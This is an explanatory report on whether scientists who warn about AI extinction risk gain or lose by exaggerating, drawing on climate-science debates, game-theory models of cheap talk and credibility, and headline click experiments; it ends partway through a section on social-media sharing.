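# Does Exaggeration Help or Hurt Scientists Who Warn About AI Risk?

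## What the dispute is about

Some scientists who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a catastrophe, and some think it could cause human extinction. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Scientists who hold these views have to decide how to talk about them in public. A frightening statement may get into the news when a careful one would not. But it may also make the speaker look foolish or dishonest, especially if a predicted date passes without a catastrophe, and fewer people may then listen to the next warning. Climate scientists have had the same argument since the late 1980s.

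People on every side of the dispute use "exaggeration" loosely, often for anything frightening. In this report, an exaggeration is a statement stronger than the speaker's own evidence or beliefs support. An alarming statement is one that frightens people, whether or not it is exaggerated.

### Four ways to exaggerate

Suppose a researcher thinks there is about a one in ten chance that AI will cause a disaster within ten years, that the disaster would kill millions, and that her figure is a rough personal guess. She can overstate this view in four ways:

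- in severity, if she says that the disaster would kill everyone;
- in probability, if she says that it is more likely than not;
- in date, if she says that the one in ten chance falls within the next three years;
- in certainty, if she says that research has shown the chance to be one in ten. The number has not moved, but she has passed off a guess as a finding.

Probability and certainty are easy to confuse. Probability is how likely an event is, and certainty is how firmly the evidence establishes that likelihood. A person can be very sure that a risk is small, or very unsure of her estimate that a risk is 50%.

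Whether a warning is exaggerated depends on what the speaker believes and how good he claims his evidence is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote about the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this was a personal estimate. If Hubinger means it, the estimate is alarming and possibly wrong, but he has not exaggerated. If he privately thought the figure was 1%, it would be hyperbole. He would also be exaggerating if he said "It will happen by 2030," because that would turn a chance of something over 10% into a certainty and bring the deadline forward by about six years. Another speaker might really have concluded that extinction will come by 2030,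 and he would exaggerate only if he claimed better evidence for it than he has.

Reporters can shift a date unintentionally. VandeHei and Allen (2026) opened *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* by reporting that three researchers had warned AI "could destroy humans this decade." One of the three, Jacob Coxon, had written "by the end of the decade," but Hubinger's timeframe ran to 2036.

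The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a harder case. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die, and they add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." The claim is conditional and gives no date. *The title is reasonable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts complaints about the title into three: that Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerated, that they are badly overconfident, and that simple, eye-catching views crowd out more accurate ones. The post rejects the charge of exaggeration on the grounds that years of consistent writing show that the two believe what the title says. That seems right, though a sincere person can still be overconfident. In their online notes to the book, which the post quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the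 title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude" and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Taken literally, then, the title expresses a little more certainty than they have. Whether that misleads readers depends on whether they take it as a shouted warning or as a forecast.

### Five things a warning can change

Whether alarm "works" depends on which effect one measures. A warning can change how many people come across it (reach), how worried they are (concern), how much they believe the person who gave it (trust), what the public does (public action), and what rules governments or companies adopt (policy).

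A warning often has one of these effects without the others. Hubinger's post showed 40.2 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it a day or so later, but the count doesn't show how many of those viewers believed him. A message can frighten people while lowering their opinion of the messenger. A worried public may do nothing, and a government may act on the advice of a few officials when most voters have never heard of the problem.

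Each kind of evidence therefore has to be assessed separately for each of the five outcomes. Counts of clicks and shares measure reach. An experiment that ends with a questionnaire can measure concern, trust and, at most, what people intend to do. Studies of storm warnings can record what people actually did. Researchers studying policy have little choice but to trace individual cases. A finding that alarm raises one of the five outcomes is weak evidence about the other four.

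### Schneider's dilemma

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known statement of the strategic question in an interview with Jonathan Schell for "Our fragile earth" (*Discover*, October 1989). *Google and the quote doctors*, a 2005 post on the blog Crooked Timber, gives the full reference. Schneider said that he and his colleagues, as scientists, owed people the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat. But as human beings they also wanted to prevent a disastrous change in the climate, which he said required broad public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide how to balance being effective with being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

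For years, critics quoted the middle of this passage without its ending. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society, and misquoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth." Simon told the editor about the error once the issue was in print. In a reply in the same paper, Schneider objected to both the invented words and the cropping. He wrote that his complaint in 1989 was about soundbites, because nobody gets enough time in the media to cover all the caveats or present all the plausible threats. According to Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world*, he also described the passage as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media.

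The defence is fair to the passage as a whole, but "we have to" sounds more like a rule than a complaint, so it is understandable that opponents seized on it. Following the advice it seems to give would also be hyperbole under the definition above, because a speaker who leaves out her doubts overstates her certainty even if everything she says is true.

Schneider's own proposed solutions get much less attention. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. He urged scientists who give probabilities to say which are objective and which are subjective, and what each is based on. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a value judgment.

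### The opposite worry

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to understate, whereas Schneider's dilemma assumes that scientists are tempted to exaggerate. They reviewed studies that compared later measurements with the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Most of the errors were on the low side, though the IPCC's first report projected more warming than followed. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama." They attribute it to scientists valuing restraint and so demanding more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one.

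Fear of attack also pushes scientists to hold back warnings. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell." Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers in an interview that "if you cry wolf too often, then nobody believes you anymore." He also suggested that, for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses had been worse than the figures in the report. In reply, the paper asks what scientists are keeping their credibility for if they protect it by holding back a warning. Credibility here means how far an audience believes a speaker because it thinks her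 honest and competent.

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt (2019) called the evidence for this "weak tea." He thinks the examples show a preference for things scientists can calculate and some badly hedged predictions, but no particular fear of drama. The IPCC's treatment of ice sheets can be read either way. For its 2007 report, the panel left rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level range because it had no models it trusted, and arrived at 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres. Schmidt also points out that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions. He and others attacked forecasts that Arctic sea ice was about to vanish, on the grounds that the forecasters had merely extended a curve.

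He complains that the thesis is hard to debunk because reticent scientists will not admit to reticence. Shanklin more or less did admit it, though he was describing other people's guesses. A commenter who signed as "stefan" replied to Schmidt that ridicule from colleagues makes it safer to stay in the moderate mainstream, and that consensus reports drift towards whatever everybody can accept. On the other side, the agricultural researcher Amber Kerr wrote in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* that predictions of the overall pace of warming have been broadly accurate since at least 1990. These claims are compatible, since climate scientists seem to have predicted the warming about right but underestimated some of its effects, above all sea level rise. The reason for those underestimates is still in dispute.

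### Who holds what about AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, is unusual among those who think alarm does harm because he shares many of the alarmists' aims and wants much more work on AI safety. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* addresses people who announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches humans at most mental work) was only a few years off. He argues that they sped AI up when they wanted to slow it down, because they gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He also says they drowned out calmer forecasts, and that "we may wind up with a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives, with people no longer believing warnings when they need them. His argument relies on his view that the short forecasts were badly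 wrong, which the people he criticises would not accept.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) complains that talk of doom wins clicks and draws attention away from fraud, deepfakes and the theft of artists' work, which need laws now. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, so he is not accusing them of hyperbole in the strict sense. He objects that Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air" and that interviewers never ask where it came from. That is a fair question about any such figure. A guess presented as personal is not hyperbole, however thin its basis, but it becomes hyperbole when somebody repeats it as a measurement. Three weeks later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball wrote that the real disagreement is over the framing and the assumption that those who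 make the technology must know best what it will do.

James A. Lewis, of the Washington think tank CSIS, more bluntly calls the extinction claim nonsense in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He sees it as the latest in a series of panics about things like famine and overpopulation, and warns that exaggerated fear leads to bad laws. The online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book responds in *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?* that some alarms were correct. For example, certain industrial chemicals really were destroying the ozone layer until a treaty banned them. These past cases don't establish whether the alarm about AI is correct.

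Yudkowsky and Soares hold that blunt words about AI are accurate and that softer ones mislead. Some campaigners prefer to talk to politicians about job losses or AI-assisted terrorism rather than extinction. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against this approach. Listeners notice when a speaker's stated concern is not his main one, and trust him less. Officials are more ready to discuss extinction than campaigners think. Measures against deepfakes or terrorists would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. And there may not be time to introduce the subject gradually.

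Soares's earlier essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he heads, shows how hard this is to test. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes advising the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to be far more explicit about extinction. They did not follow his advice, and the bill was vetoed. A friend who had helped write it thought it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid, because people who truly expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports. He concedes that the episode fits both readings. His newer evidence is the reception of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, and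 at the time of writing none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public. At best, this is evidence about concern and trust among a small elite, not about effects on policy. Soares also limits his advice to content, and accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

Some insiders support the claim that people in the field hold back. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice fear in private. His former colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If they are right, AI has its own version of least drama. But outsiders can't check private conversations, and both men were arguing for a position.

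Others want scientists to state their sincere estimates plainly and include the uncertainty, much as Schneider advised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with the title except that he would put "probably" before "dies." Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of extinction was at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Schmidt takes the same position on climate. He doubts that overstating or understating the risk achieves much, because nobody can predict the effect of a given piece of communication.

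This advice and Soares's are equivalent for a speaker with a clear and high estimate, and Hubinger's sentence satisfies both. They differ for people whose honest view is vague. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger that he did not know his own probability of literal extinction, but that there were several ways for AI to go badly and that the pace was "frankly terrifying." His post had about half a million views when Zeteo copied it, compared with 40 million for Hubinger's. Hubinger wrote first and has the more senior job, so the missing number may have had nothing to do with the difference in views.

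## What theory says about attention and credibility

Two posts are too few to show what draws an audience or wins its belief, but theory bears on both. Theories of how messages compete for attention mostly imply that alarm helps, while theories of when listeners believe what they hear mostly imply that restraint does, with exceptions that apply to scientists in particular.

### Competing for notice

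Herbert Simon pointed out in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." People with more to read than time to read it have to choose, and messages compete for their attention. This competition, now called the attention economy, puts careful scientists at a disadvantage, because readers choose what to open before they know what is in it, and a caveat takes longer to read than a headline. Simon's argument implies that most messages will go unread, but not that negative or frightening ones will do better than the rest. Researchers have since tested that separate claim on real headlines.

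Holding attention is harder than getting it. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" through which many American public problems pass, usually in this order:

1. The problem exists and may be at its worst. Some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. Some dramatic event alarms the public. People are also wildly confident that somebody can fix the problem soon.
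3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about it, and others are bored. By now another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals. Any agencies and programmes that the government set up during the excitement mostly carry on.

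In this account, attention fades even after correct warnings, and false alarms don't cause the loss of interest. So if public interest in AI risk dropped a year after a burst of warnings, that alone would not show a cry-wolf effect, which is a fall in belief or response caused by earlier false alarms.

Downs thought the cycle applied mainly to problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. Extinction from AI only partly fits this description. Many people benefit from the technology, but nobody has yet suffered the harm, and whether the subject stays exciting depends on what AI systems do next.

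The fifth stage is the most important for policy. Downs based his cycle on his own impressions, so Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested parts of it by counting the 2,071 times the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the peaks in public concern. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. This loosely fits Downs's claim about what a burst of attention leaves behind. However, one of the five areas was defence, which peaked because of the Second World War rather than campaigning, and Peters and Hogwood admit that a reorganised office may go on doing exactly what it did before.

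Still, the finding gives people some reason to exaggerate. A scare that lasts six months may be long enough to get a law passed or an agency founded, and those will outlast the public's interest.

### How an alarm feeds itself

Downs says little about how the alarm of the second stage takes hold. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, offers a mechanism. It starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Suppose a few residents say in public that buried chemicals are poisoning their neighbourhood. Some neighbours know nothing about chemicals and reasonably take other people's apparent belief as information. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or even join in, to stay on good terms with everyone. As more people talk about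 the danger, it comes to mind more easily and so seems more likely to the next person who hears of it. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade.

Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a chemical dump. They imagine a resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting. She can share her doubts with other sceptics, and she reads editorials that agree with her. As weeks pass, she meets fewer people who voice such doubts, and she begins to wonder what she has missed. Eventually she joins in, leaving the remaining sceptics with one fewer ally. Some newspapers contributed to this process by reporting dioxin at 250 to 5,000 times the level that the government considered safe. People who had heard such figures tended to keep their own estimates too high.

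Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs." Some choose their words tactically, but many, perhaps most, more or less believe their own claims, partly because everyone they know believes them. Similarly, if AI researchers mostly talk to one another about risk, they could honestly give a high estimate that reflects their colleagues' views more than the evidence, and researchers in a different laboratory could give a low estimate for the same reason.

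A cascade can do good. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a world where global warming is serious but people treat anyone who mentions it as a fanatic. Many who privately think it is serious will be afraid to say so until someone else raises the alarm. Kuran and Sunstein add that a cascade can also hide a serious danger, when worried people fall silent.

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, *Fortune* business editor Lichtenberg (2026) applied the theory to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which drew over 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg argued that a cascade can amplify a true warning "exactly as readily as a false one," so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that he is right. The conclusion is sound, but "exactly" slightly overstates the case, because Kuran and Sunstein say that people with good information of their own may resist a cascade. True claims should therefore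 have an advantage wherever people can check them. That advantage is probably small here, because hardly anyone can check a claim about superintelligence.

Two other points in Kuran and Sunstein's paper count against relying on alarm. First, opponents of a warning often invoke the boy who cried wolf, and every failed prediction gives them another example. Second, heavy media coverage does not guarantee that people will act. In the early 1980s the American media were full of reports about AIDS and unprotected sex, yet late in the decade a significant share of gay men were still taking potentially fatal risks.

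### Why listeners discount cheap claims

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it carries no direct penalty for the speaker. Posting a probability of extinction on social media is cheap talk in this sense. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a job applicant to explain when such statements carry information. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but the firm, Rayco, does not, and it must decide whether to give her a hard job or an easy one. If she would prefer the hard job when her ability is high and the easy job when it is low, she will tell the truth, and Rayco can believe her. But if the hard job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

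According to Farrell and Rabin, people take words at their usual meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A scientist who warns that AI could kill everyone would die too, so she has a strong reason to report the danger correctly. But a suspicious listener may think she wants donations, book sales or, if she works for an AI company, the free publicity that Marcus complains about.

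Most cases lie somewhere between full trust and none. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model a speaker who wants the listener's belief to be somewhat above the truth, but not as high as possible. They show that she can convey only a rough range in which the truth lies.

Here is an example with numbers. A scientist knows the true risk, and the public starts out thinking every figure from 0 to 100% equally likely. She would like people to believe a figure 10 points above the truth, and they know this about her. If she names exact figures, they will subtract 10, so she will add 20, and soon exact figures mean nothing. But two vague messages survive. She says "the risk is low" when the truth is below 30% and "the risk is high" when it is above, and the public settles on the middle of each range, which is 15% or 65%. If the truth is 20%, she wants people to believe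 30%. Since 15% is closer to that than 65% is, she honestly says "low." The only exaggeration on offer is too big for her. (The dividing line is at 30% because a scientist there wants people to believe 40%, which is 25 points from both 15% and 65%.)

Her message loses precision because people who hear "high" can't tell whether she means 35% or 95%. If she wants to push them 25 points or more above the truth, the dividing line drops to zero and nothing she says is informative.

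Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, generalizes Sally's second case. If a speaker always wants the same response and nothing limits what he can say, he cannot persuade a rational listener, because he would send the persuasive message whatever he knew. Little also explains that, for any speaker, a rational listener's average belief across all the messages she might hear must equal her belief beforehand. So if a scientist's loud warning would raise her estimate of the risk, his failure to give one must lower it. If he sounds the alarm about every new AI model, she cannot use his warnings to judge which models are riskier.

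Exaggeration usually has some downside for the speaker, if only a bad conscience or the risk of exposure. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds this downside to the model and finds what he calls language inflation, in which almost every speaker claims more than the truth. Listeners expect this and discount the claims, so the exaggeration generally doesn't mislead them. But they would also discount an accurate statement and end up believing less than the truth, so speakers exaggerate to offset the discount. Kartik gives the example of stockbrokers' analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations for a company's shares when their firm has a business relationship with it. The scale of claims in his model also has an upper limit, so the speakers with the most extreme information all make the same few maximal claims, and listeners can't tell them apart. Warnings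 about AI have much the same problem, since very few claims are stronger than "everyone will die."

This suggests a defence of hyperbole, that a plain statement misleads when everyone else exaggerates. The defence works only if the audience knows how much to discount. A newcomer who takes an inflated figure literally ends up with a false belief, and so does an experienced reader who discounts a sincere one. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. If so, exaggeration works better at first than these models imply, but scientists also need it less, because people are more likely to believe plain statements.

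### Reputation and the missed date

Those models cover a single conversation, but scientists warn repeatedly, and listeners can compare old warnings with what happened. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent deciding whether to trust someone with unknown motives. In the model, people earn trust by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, but they can sometimes gain by exploiting that trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in models of this type, an adviser usually builds trust early on and then destroys it by exploiting it.

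A well-meaning scientist could reason in the same way. If she thinks one vote in a legislature will settle the future of AI, she may decide to sacrifice all her credibility to influence that vote.

Dishonest advisers are sometimes never found out. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to financial insiders and gurus whose private information is itself unreliable. Honest advisers then make wrong calls too, so the public can't be sure that any particular wrong call was a lie, and an opportunist can mislead the market repeatedly without being fully exposed. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are similarly hard to discredit. If someone gives a 20% chance of disaster and none happens, that doesn't show they exaggerated, because they had said that no disaster was the more likely outcome.

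How much credibility he should lose depends on the number he gave. Suppose a listener gives 50% to "the warner is right about the risk" and 50% to "the true risk is 1%." The warner has said that there is a 20% chance of disaster in the coming period, and the period passes quietly. If he was right, the chance of a quiet period was 80%. If the true risk is 1%, it was 99%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, weights each view by the chance it gave to what happened:

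0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.447, or about 45%.

Now suppose he had said 95%. That gives the quiet period only a 5% chance, so the calculation becomes 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.99), which is about 5%. The table shows the results for both warners, along with the listener's estimate of the risk in the next period. Her estimate is an average of the two views, weighted by how much she believes each.

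| | Warner said 20% | Warner said 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the warner at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Listener's estimate of the risk at the start | 10.5% | 48% |
| Belief after one quiet period | 45% | 5% |
| Listener's estimate after one quiet period | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Belief after three quiet periods | 35% | about 0.01% |
| Listener's estimate after three quiet periods | 7.6% | 1% |

The bolder warner causes much more concern for one period, but after that he has less influence than the other. A single quiet period damages the credibility of the one who said 95% about as much as fourteen would damage the credibility of the one who said 20%.

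The example favors the bold warner by giving his claim the same 50% at the start, whereas the cheap-talk models imply that listeners would be warier of it. If the listener gave it only 10%, her initial estimate of the risk would be 10.4%, almost the same as after the modest claim, so he would have gained nothing by exaggerating even before the period began. The example is also too harsh on him, because a real listener has more than two views to choose from and might conclude that he was right about the danger but wrong about the date. Forecasts of extinction have the further problem that people can only ever see them fail, because nobody would survive to see one come true.

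Concern for reputation doesn't always make people more accurate. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) showed that an honest adviser who worries about looking biased has a reason to lie, even though she and the decision maker want the same thing. If she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information at all. Brysse and colleagues attribute similar behaviour to climate scientists, and Coxon said much the same about executives who try to sound sensible in the press. But Little notes that speakers who want to look competent may also make stronger claims than their information warrants. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether concern for reputation makes a scientist too timid or too bold, because that depends on whether she is more afraid of seeming hysterical or of seeming ignorant.

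### What a resignation adds

Unlike cheap talk, a costly signal requires the speaker to give something up. It can reveal what the speaker believes if people who believed otherwise would rarely make the same sacrifice. One example is leaving a well-paid job at an AI company because of the danger.

Suppose that each year one in ten researchers who truly fear a catastrophe would resign in protest, compared with one in a hundred of those who only say they fear it. A listener who is 50% confident that a particular researcher is sincere should become about 91% confident if he resigns. If he stays, her confidence should fall only to about 48%, because on these invented figures most sincere researchers stay too. Critics ask why Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but on these figures his staying would be only weak evidence that he is insincere. He may think he can do more good there.

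A resignation is evidence that a person is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people who are sincerely mistaken resign too. It is also weaker evidence of sincerity when the person gives up less by leaving, for instance if they already have an offer from another laboratory or if the publicity is worth more to them than the salary. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. For listeners, his departure may have mattered mainly because his employer no longer had any hold over what he said.

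Making a personal sacrifice does not guarantee an audience either. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, and roughly one million in two days for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. He thinks timing explains much of the difference, because by September 2026 Americans had turned against data centres and were more willing to hear bad news about AI. His guess is plausible, and it makes the size of the response weak evidence of how well Coxon chose his words.

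### Reach multiplied by belief

Suppose a warning's effect is the number of people it reaches (attention) multiplied by the share who believe it (credibility), and give a careful warning a score of 1. If exaggerating multiplies reach by five and halves belief, the exaggerated warning scores 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Suppose the predicted date then passes without a disaster, and belief in the exaggerator falls to a twentieth of belief in a careful speaker. The exaggerator's next warning scores 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, even if it still reaches five times as many people.

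Which speaker does better depends on the number of warnings. After two, the exaggerator's total is 2.75 and the careful speaker's is 2. They are level at 3 after the third, and the careful speaker is ahead from the fourth. Someone with a short deadline might use this to justify hyperbole, reasoning that if there will be only one or two chances to influence the decision, the later losses will never happen. This argument is dangerous to accept because the people who find it most convincing are those surest of their deadline, and if they are wrong about it, they will still need their credibility.

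All these numbers are invented. A twentieth is a severe penalty, and studies of tornado warnings give some idea of how people respond to real false alarms. The arithmetic also leaves out several things. People forget, and by 2030 most voters may not know about a forecast that embarrassed its author in 2027. New audiences arrive who never heard the first warning. Both help the exaggerator. But the officials, journalists and fellow scientists who matter most for policy have longer memories than the public, and opponents will remind them of failed forecasts. A speaker could therefore keep a large audience while losing the few dozen listeners who could have acted on what he said.

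A failed prediction by one AI scientist may also lower belief in all of them, if listeners don't distinguish between them. The scientist who exaggerated gains all of the extra audience but suffers only part of the lost credibility. So even if each scientist weighed his own gains and losses correctly, the group would exaggerate more than is good for it. This is a more general version of Marcus's fear that people will ignore warnings when real AGI arrives. Marcus thinks the short forecasts were badly wrong, but this argument requires only that some of them were and that the public lumps the forecasters together.

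### Whether a small honest number is enough

Scientists may not need to exaggerate a risk to justify a precaution, though the discussion so far assumes that they gain by doing so. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. The expected loss without the precaution is p × L, so the precaution is worth its cost whenever p is greater than C/L. If a safety measure costs $1 billion and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a probability above one in a thousand is enough. A scientist who believes the probability is 2% can already justify the measure, and claiming 50% would risk her credibility without changing that conclusion.

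Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk, defends the same principle without the formula in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He says that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks that when eight billion lives are at stake, the standard should be at least as strict as in commercial aviation, which by his rough count has one serious accident in every 10 million flights.

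Price argues that the two sides of the AI debate therefore do not carry equal burdens of proof. A hospital emergency room accepts many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so much worse. Similarly, he says, people who want to set extinction aside need to be extremely sure they are right, whereas those who want others to take it seriously only need to show that it is not wildly improbable. He is criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk as "fearmongering."

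Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI, which is much like Ball's complaint about numbers out of thin air. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to go on either, and that decision makers often have to work with rough expert judgment. He concedes that those engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas the machines AI scientists fear did not yet exist. The second objection is "Pascal's mugging," the worry that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price thinks this doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

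The mugging objection does reveal a weakness in the argument as advice against hyperbole. The rule removes the temptation to inflate the probability but not the loss, since inflating the loss lowers the threshold, C/L, until even a small honest probability exceeds it. The rule also leaves out most of what people disagree about. Safety audits are cheap, but a worldwide halt to AI research would be very expensive, and nobody knows how much either would reduce the risk. If a precaution removes only a tenth of the danger, the threshold is ten times higher. An honest estimate of 2% could therefore justify some measures and not others, which gives a scientist who wants the expensive ones a reason to wish her estimate were higher.

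The more practical reply is that audiences don't reason like this. Many people may hear "2%" as "it won't happen," and if so, a number that should be enough has no effect. Price's own paper gives this some support. He wrote it because he thought the editors of a leading scientific journal had missed the principle, which he says is "easily overlooked" even by people who should know better. If he is right, voters can certainly overlook it too.

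But it does not follow that scientists should inflate the number. Price's remedy is to teach the principle, and he offers "big bang, low bar" as a slogan that people might remember as readily as "correlation is not causation." Kuran and Sunstein's work suggests that, if people judge risks by how easily they can picture them, a concrete description of how a disaster could unfold might raise concern without any change in the stated probability. This would not be hyperbole so long as the speaker also said how likely she thought the disaster was. Some scientists in this dispute already give high estimates. Hubinger and Nanda both put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and few people would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing. A scientist whose honest figure is 1% or less has a harder task, because she may have good reason to want precautions but be unable to state the risk in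 a way that is both accurate and frightening.

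## What spreads in news and on social media

The arithmetic about reach and belief assumed that exaggerating multiplies a warning's audience by five. Researchers who have measured how wording changes audience size, mainly by counting clicks on headlines and shares of posts, usually find much smaller effects. In the best experiment, frightening words slightly reduced clicks.

### Clicks on headlines

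That experiment comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, then tested the most promising few to see which got the most clicks. Each visitor saw one at random, and every headline in a test led to the same story, so the wording is the most likely cause of any consistent difference in clicks.

For *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained the records of 22,743 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests covered about 105,000 headlines. Upworthy displayed them more than 370 million times, and they drew about 5.7 million clicks. The researchers removed tests that had only one headline, which left 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines to analyse.

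They then counted how many words in each headline appeared on standard lists of negative and positive words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. On average, only 1.39% of displays led to a click, so an extra negative word means about 1,422 clicks per 100,000 displays instead of 1,390.

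Negative words aren't always frightening. The most common ones in the data were "wrong," "bad" and "awful." In a second analysis, Robertson and colleagues used separate word lists for four emotions, and predicted that fear, anger and sadness would all attract clicks. Only sadness did. Increasing the share of sad words in a headline by one standard deviation (a measure of how much headlines typically differ) raised the odds of a click by 0.7%. The same increase in fear words lowered the odds by 0.7%, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Word lists detect emotion crudely and both effects are tiny, so this doesn't prove that frightening headlines put readers off, but it is some evidence against the assumption that fear attracts clicks.

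Longer Upworthy headlines also got more clicks, and length had a larger effect than negativity. This is mildly good news for scientists who want to include a caveat, though Upworthy probably used the extra words to tease readers, not to express doubt. Upworthy's later headlines drew fewer clicks, and Robertson and colleagues think readers may have got used to the style. Readers could get used to alarming language about AI in the same way.

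The tests are more than a decade old, and the researchers sorted the stories into topics that did not include science or technology. Negative words had the strongest effect in stories about government and the economy, probably the closest category to AI policy.

### Shares on social media

Earlier studies linked fear and anger to sharing, but Robertson and colleagues did not link them to more clicks. They suggest this may be because people share in public, whereas they click in private. Someone may share an article to show which side she is on or to warn her friends, even if she has little interest in reading it.

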